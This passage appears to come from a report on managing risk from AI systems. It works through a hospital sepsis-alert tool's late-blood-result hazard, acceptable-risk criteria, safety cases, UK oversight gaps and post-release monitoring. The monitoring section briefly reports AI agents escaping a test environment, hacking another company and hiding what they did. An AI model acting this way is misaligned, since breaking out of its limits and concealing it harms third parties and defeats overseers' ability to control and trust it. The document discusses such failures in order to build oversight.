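For the remaining delays, the company can add a safeguard. When a patient's newest result is more than an hour old, the tool stops showing a score and applies a fixed rule to blood pressure, pulse and breathing. Without this safeguard, the tool could show a normal-looking score based on old data. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of approach failure management, and give the example of a train that halts when it fails.

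The original estimate was that late results prevent eight alerts a year, which leads to one lasting injury. The measures change that estimate as follows:

| Measure | Assumed effect | Lasting injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 |
| On-screen warning | Nurses act on a third of warnings | 0.67 |
| Fixed rule | Flags six of the eight patients | 0.25 |
| Separate queue | Late results fall from 2% to 0.4% | 0.2 |
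| Separate queue and fixed rule | Both | 0.05 |

The warning does worst because it works only if the nurse sees it, understands it, believes it, finds time to act and then does the right thing. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, so the warning fails 67% of the time. The true failure rate may be higher, since the nurses who act on warnings are probably the ones who would have spotted the patient anyway. Late results also come when the hospital is full, so the warning appears when nurses have the least time to read it.

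Training has similar weaknesses, and its effect fades as staff leave. Both training and warnings also make it easier to blame the nurse. A warning is still useful as a stopgap, because the company can add one within days while the laboratory reorganises its queue.

### Testing the measures and accepting the rest

The team has to check that each measure works as designed and that it protects patients. To test the fixed rule, engineers delay blood results 300 times in a copy of the hospital's system, and the rule takes over every time. They then run it on the records of 200 past patients with sepsis, leaving out the blood results, and it flags 150, or 75% (95% interval roughly 70% to 80%). The laboratory times its results for four weeks, including some busy Sundays, to see whether the new queue works.

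The measures can create new hazards. The separate queue might slow down samples from the emergency department, where some patients are sicker. The fixed rule will also cause false alarms. If 0.4% of the tool's 200,000 scores a year would have used old results, and the rule flags 5% of those patients, that makes about 40 extra alerts, nearly all of them false. The nurses already get 950 false alarms, so they could probably handle 40 more, but the team should ask them.

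The residual risk is one lasting injury every 20 years at this hospital, which the medical director can reasonably accept for the hospital's own patients. The company has to consider every hospital that buys the tool, and if 500 similar hospitals do, the same rate means 25 injuries a year. The medical director and a representative of the company should both sign to accept the risk, and neither person's bonus should depend on the launch date. US federal agencies must already have a named person accept the risk of a high-impact system.

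A company may prefer to leave the whole decision to the hospital. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to find risks or prevent harm. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. For the late results, this means the hospital is responsible for the laboratory queue and the company for what the tool does when results are old.

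Somebody also has to judge the combined risk from all the hazards. The European draft standard *AI Risk Management* makes evaluating the overall residual risk a separate step with its own criteria. Forty hazards that each cause 0.05 injuries a year would together cause two a year, even though every entry in the log looks acceptable.

### How much risk is acceptable

The draft leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the provider. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests three sources for them: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of domain experts, users and others who know the setting well.

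Three common types of criteria give different answers for the sepsis tool. Suppose that staff recognise 350 of the 500 sepsis patients in time without the tool, and 440 with it, even if nobody does anything about the late results. Suppose also that the fixed threshold allows each hazard to cause at most one lasting injury per 100,000 admissions, or 0.1 a year at this hospital.

| Criterion | Release with no measures? | Release with the queue and the fixed rule? | Is more needed? |
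|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | No, 1 is above 0.1 | Yes, 0.05 is below 0.1 | No |
| No worse than current practice | Yes, 440 is more than 350 | Yes | No |
| As far as practicable | No, good measures are available | Yes, if nothing else is practicable | Yes, any further measure worth its cost |

A *fixed threshold* is easy to check and treats every patient alike, but it can delay a tool that would do far more good than harm. If one in four treatment delays causes lasting injury, recognising 90 more patients in time each year prevents about 22 injuries. Waiting six months for the tool to meet the threshold would then lead to 11 more injuries from slow treatment, while avoiding about half an injury from late results.

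*No worse than current practice* avoids that mistake, but the company can make the tool look good by choosing a hospital with poor current practice. Some patients can also lose out even when the average improves. If nurses used to spot 30 of the 50 sepsis patients on chemotherapy and now spot 25 because they trust the tool, that group is worse off even though the total number of sepsis patients spotted rose by 90. A tool that helps overall could also be deployed with a fault that would take a week to fix.

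Reduction *as far as practicable* deals with that last problem. Under a version of it in British safety law, an employer must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a backup laboratory link would cost $20,000 a year and halve the remaining risk from 0.05 injuries a year to 0.025, which is $800,000 per injury avoided. A $2,000 change to the screen that prevented 0.005 injuries a year for ten years would cost $40,000 per injury avoided. The hospital should clearly change the screen, while people could reasonably disagree about the link. The weakness of this approach is that it sets no upper limit on risk, so it would allow a very dangerous system if no practicable precaution worked.

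The three tests work better together. The hospital can compare the tool with current practice, separately for each group of patients, to decide whether the tool should exist at all. It can use practicability to decide what to fix, and a fixed ceiling on risk to rule out any hazard that is too dangerous whatever the benefits. If delaying the release would itself injure people, the hospital can release the tool with a stopgap, such as a phone call from the laboratory whenever results are late, and set a date for the permanent measure.

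### Why rights don't fit the arithmetic

None of this works well for interference with fundamental rights. Suppose the company wants to keep every patient's named records indefinitely because the extra data would help the tool detect kidney problems in five more patients a year. There is no common measure for weighing five people's kidneys against 10,000 people's privacy, and the patients who benefit would mostly not be the ones whose privacy is reduced.

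The draft standard divides rights into *absolute* ones, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, and *qualified* ones, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. The prohibition of torture is absolute, so no benefit can justify breaching it. Privacy is qualified, so a court would ask whether the law permits the interference and whether it is necessary and proportionate to the aim. If the tool would improve just as much with the names removed, keeping them is unnecessary, even if the tool saves many patients.

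Rights can sometimes give way, because proportionality involves some weighing, but a low probability doesn't excuse an unlawful act. A welfare office can't defend a discriminatory refusal by showing that such refusals affect only one claimant in 10,000. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that rights were respected, since people may never learn of the interference.

A measure against a health hazard can also affect rights. To test the fixed rule, the hospital might log how quickly each nurse responds to it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and a manager could easily use this log the same way. Recording response times by ward instead of by nurse would still let the team test the rule.

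### The safety case

The log covers each hazard separately, while a safety case combines the evidence into a single argument about the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to apply to a given operating environment. A case for one hospital's adult wards therefore doesn't cover the children's ward.

The part about late results could start from this claim: late blood results do not expose patients on the adult wards to unacceptable risk. The argument is that results are rarely late, that the fixed rule takes over when they are, that nurses respond in time, and that the remaining risk meets the hospital's criteria. Each step needs evidence:

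| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Results are rarely late | Four weeks of laboratory times | No large batch arrived in those weeks |
| The fixed rule takes over | 300 simulated delays | Real delays that also give old results a new time stamp |
| The rule flags most of these patients | 150 of 200 past patients | Staff now record vital signs later than they used to |
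| Nurses respond in time | Timed exercises on the ward | Nurses hurried because somebody was watching |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Signed criteria and calculation | The estimate that staff spot half the patients is wrong |

The right-hand column is meant to counter the most serious objection to safety cases, that the writer starts from the conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had left about 40% of the hazards in the case open and another 30% unclassified.

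A company can reduce this problem by paying a second team to look for flaws in the argument, and by refusing to release the system until every serious hazard is resolved. Neither will help much if managers have already promised a launch date. Flaws are still easier to find in an explicit argument than in a folder of test results. For example, a night nurse who reads the fourth row can point out that the exercise took place at two in the afternoon, so it did not test conditions on the night shift.

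### Building the case for a trained model

AMLAS is a published method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It came from the University of York in 2021. The developer works through six stages alongside the ordinary development and ends each one with a written argument, based on a template:

1. Decide what the model must do for the whole system to be safe. For the sepsis tool, the nurse must get an alert in time when a patient is developing sepsis.
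2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can test. The guidance gives the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position. The requirement for its model is that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. For the sepsis model, the requirements might be a minimum recall and a maximum false-alarm rate.
3. Specify, collect and check the data. They should include records with late and missing blood results.
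4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify that the finished model meets the requirements.
6. Put it into the real system and test the two together, with the real laboratory feed.

A developer who finds a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one. If the model fails on patients with missing results, for example, it may need different data or a different requirement. The process takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, says it produces 34 items of safety evidence.

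The guidance warns that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are very sensitive to each hospital's rules for admitting people to intensive care, which depend on how many beds are free. It also asks developers to consider what people and simpler components contribute, including people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The fixed rule on vital signs is one such component, so it could justify a less demanding requirement for the sepsis model.

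However, AMLAS covers only the model. The safety requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk, come from domain experts or regulations, and the top-level argument explicitly assumes that they are correct. If nobody had told the company about the laboratory queue, it could have followed all six stages properly and produced a convincing case for a tool that scores patients on old results. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits the sepsis tool better than an agent built on a large language model.

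### Who checks the developer

Medical-device law already requires outside checks on the sepsis tool, but the most capable general-purpose models get less scrutiny. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release. However, the government has not introduced the binding rules that the governing party promised in 2024 for the most powerful models, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

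*Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Others include the lack of safety evidence before release, independent verification of developers' claims, compulsory incident reporting, and powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The institute depends on companies' voluntary co-operation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

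The committee concluded that the decision about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. The European draft leaves more of that decision to the provider. The committee has the better argument for models that could harm people who never chose to use them, since a company that profits from a release is badly placed to decide how much danger the public should accept. But Parliament can't decide how many false alarms a hospital ward can handle. Government could set the upper limits on risk and the evidence companies must produce, and leave details like the false alarm rate to people who know the setting.

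The government has begun to move in the same direction. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister told MPs on 30 November that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside their laboratories, and that developers should report incidents quickly. These are principles for international talks and are not yet binding. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Independent experts are less useful to the public if the company they are checking can decide what they publish.

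### Warnings that worked and warnings that didn't

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside specialists in policing, civil liberties and technology. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board could only advise, so its influence depended on Axon's willingness to follow its advice and, when Axon didn't, on the embarrassment of a mass resignation. The agreement on face recognition didn't last, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras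 that use it.

Staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina helped design Sepsis Watch, a sepsis tool that went live in 2018. They had experience of the alert system it replaced, which nurses mostly dismissed. Sepsis Watch sends its alerts to nurses on a rapid-response team, who check them and phone the doctor in the emergency department. The remedy was a different way of working instead of another on-screen warning, probably because the staff knew about the dismissed alerts before the design was settled.

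In 2014, lawyers in Australia's social services department advised that a method for calculating welfare overpayments didn't comply with the law. From 2015, the government used it anyway to claim back payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The method spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the program would treat 13 honest reports of no income as false. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. If the lawyers' advice had been entered in a hazard log, it would have stayed open until a named person answered it.

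Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and a council representing benefit recipients opposed it. In 2023, the city tried the model on real applications and found that it had new biases and performed no better than its caseworkers. The city dropped the model because of these results, not because of the recipients' warning. Many recipients objected to scoring applicants at all, and no trial could have resolved that objection.

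People inside a company may also warn of hazards, but sometimes they can do so publicly only by leaving. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the Commons committee in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to the announcement *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* lists weak whistleblower protection as one of the ten gaps it identifies.

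### Monitoring after release

After release, the hospital can check whether its experts were right by counting the steps that lead to injuries from late results. Counting the injuries themselves would take too long, because at 0.05 a year the expected wait for the first one is 20 years. Based on the log, the hospital should expect about 800 scores a year that would have used old results, or 67 a month. If there are 200 in March, the laboratory queue probably isn't working, and the hospital can fix it before anyone is hurt. Delays come in clusters, so a high count over one weekend is weaker evidence of a problem than a high count over a month.

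The hospital should decide in advance which results would make it switch the tool off, and who can give the order overnight. It also shouldn't rely on the system to report its own failures. Rough describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. A sepsis tool can also hide a failure, though not deliberately. If the data feed gives old results a new time stamp, the tool's log will show no delays.

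Some injuries will also require a formal report. The European draft uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death or serious harm to health that a system causes "directly or indirectly". The seventy-year-old man's kidney damage would probably count, even though it was a doctor who ordered his antibiotics late. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count, even if the harm isn't serious.

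During monitoring, the tool's precision may look worse the better the tool works. If a nurse responds to an alert and the doctor treats the infection so early that sepsis never develops, the records will show a false alarm. A doctor therefore has to read a sample of the records, including some for patients who had alerts but no diagnosis of sepsis.

The most useful records are those of the 100 or so patients a year who develop sepsis without any alert. Staff report only a small share of what goes wrong, so the hospital should review all of these cases instead of waiting for reports. For each one, the reviewer records why the tool missed the patient and checks whether that cause was already in the hazard log. If it was there in 80 of 100 cases, the experts foresaw 80% of these failures, and the reviewer adds the causes of the other 20 to the log. The reviewer can also ask who would have known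 about the missing causes. If several patients deteriorated while waiting for a scan, away from the monitors on the ward, the next panel should include a hospital porter.
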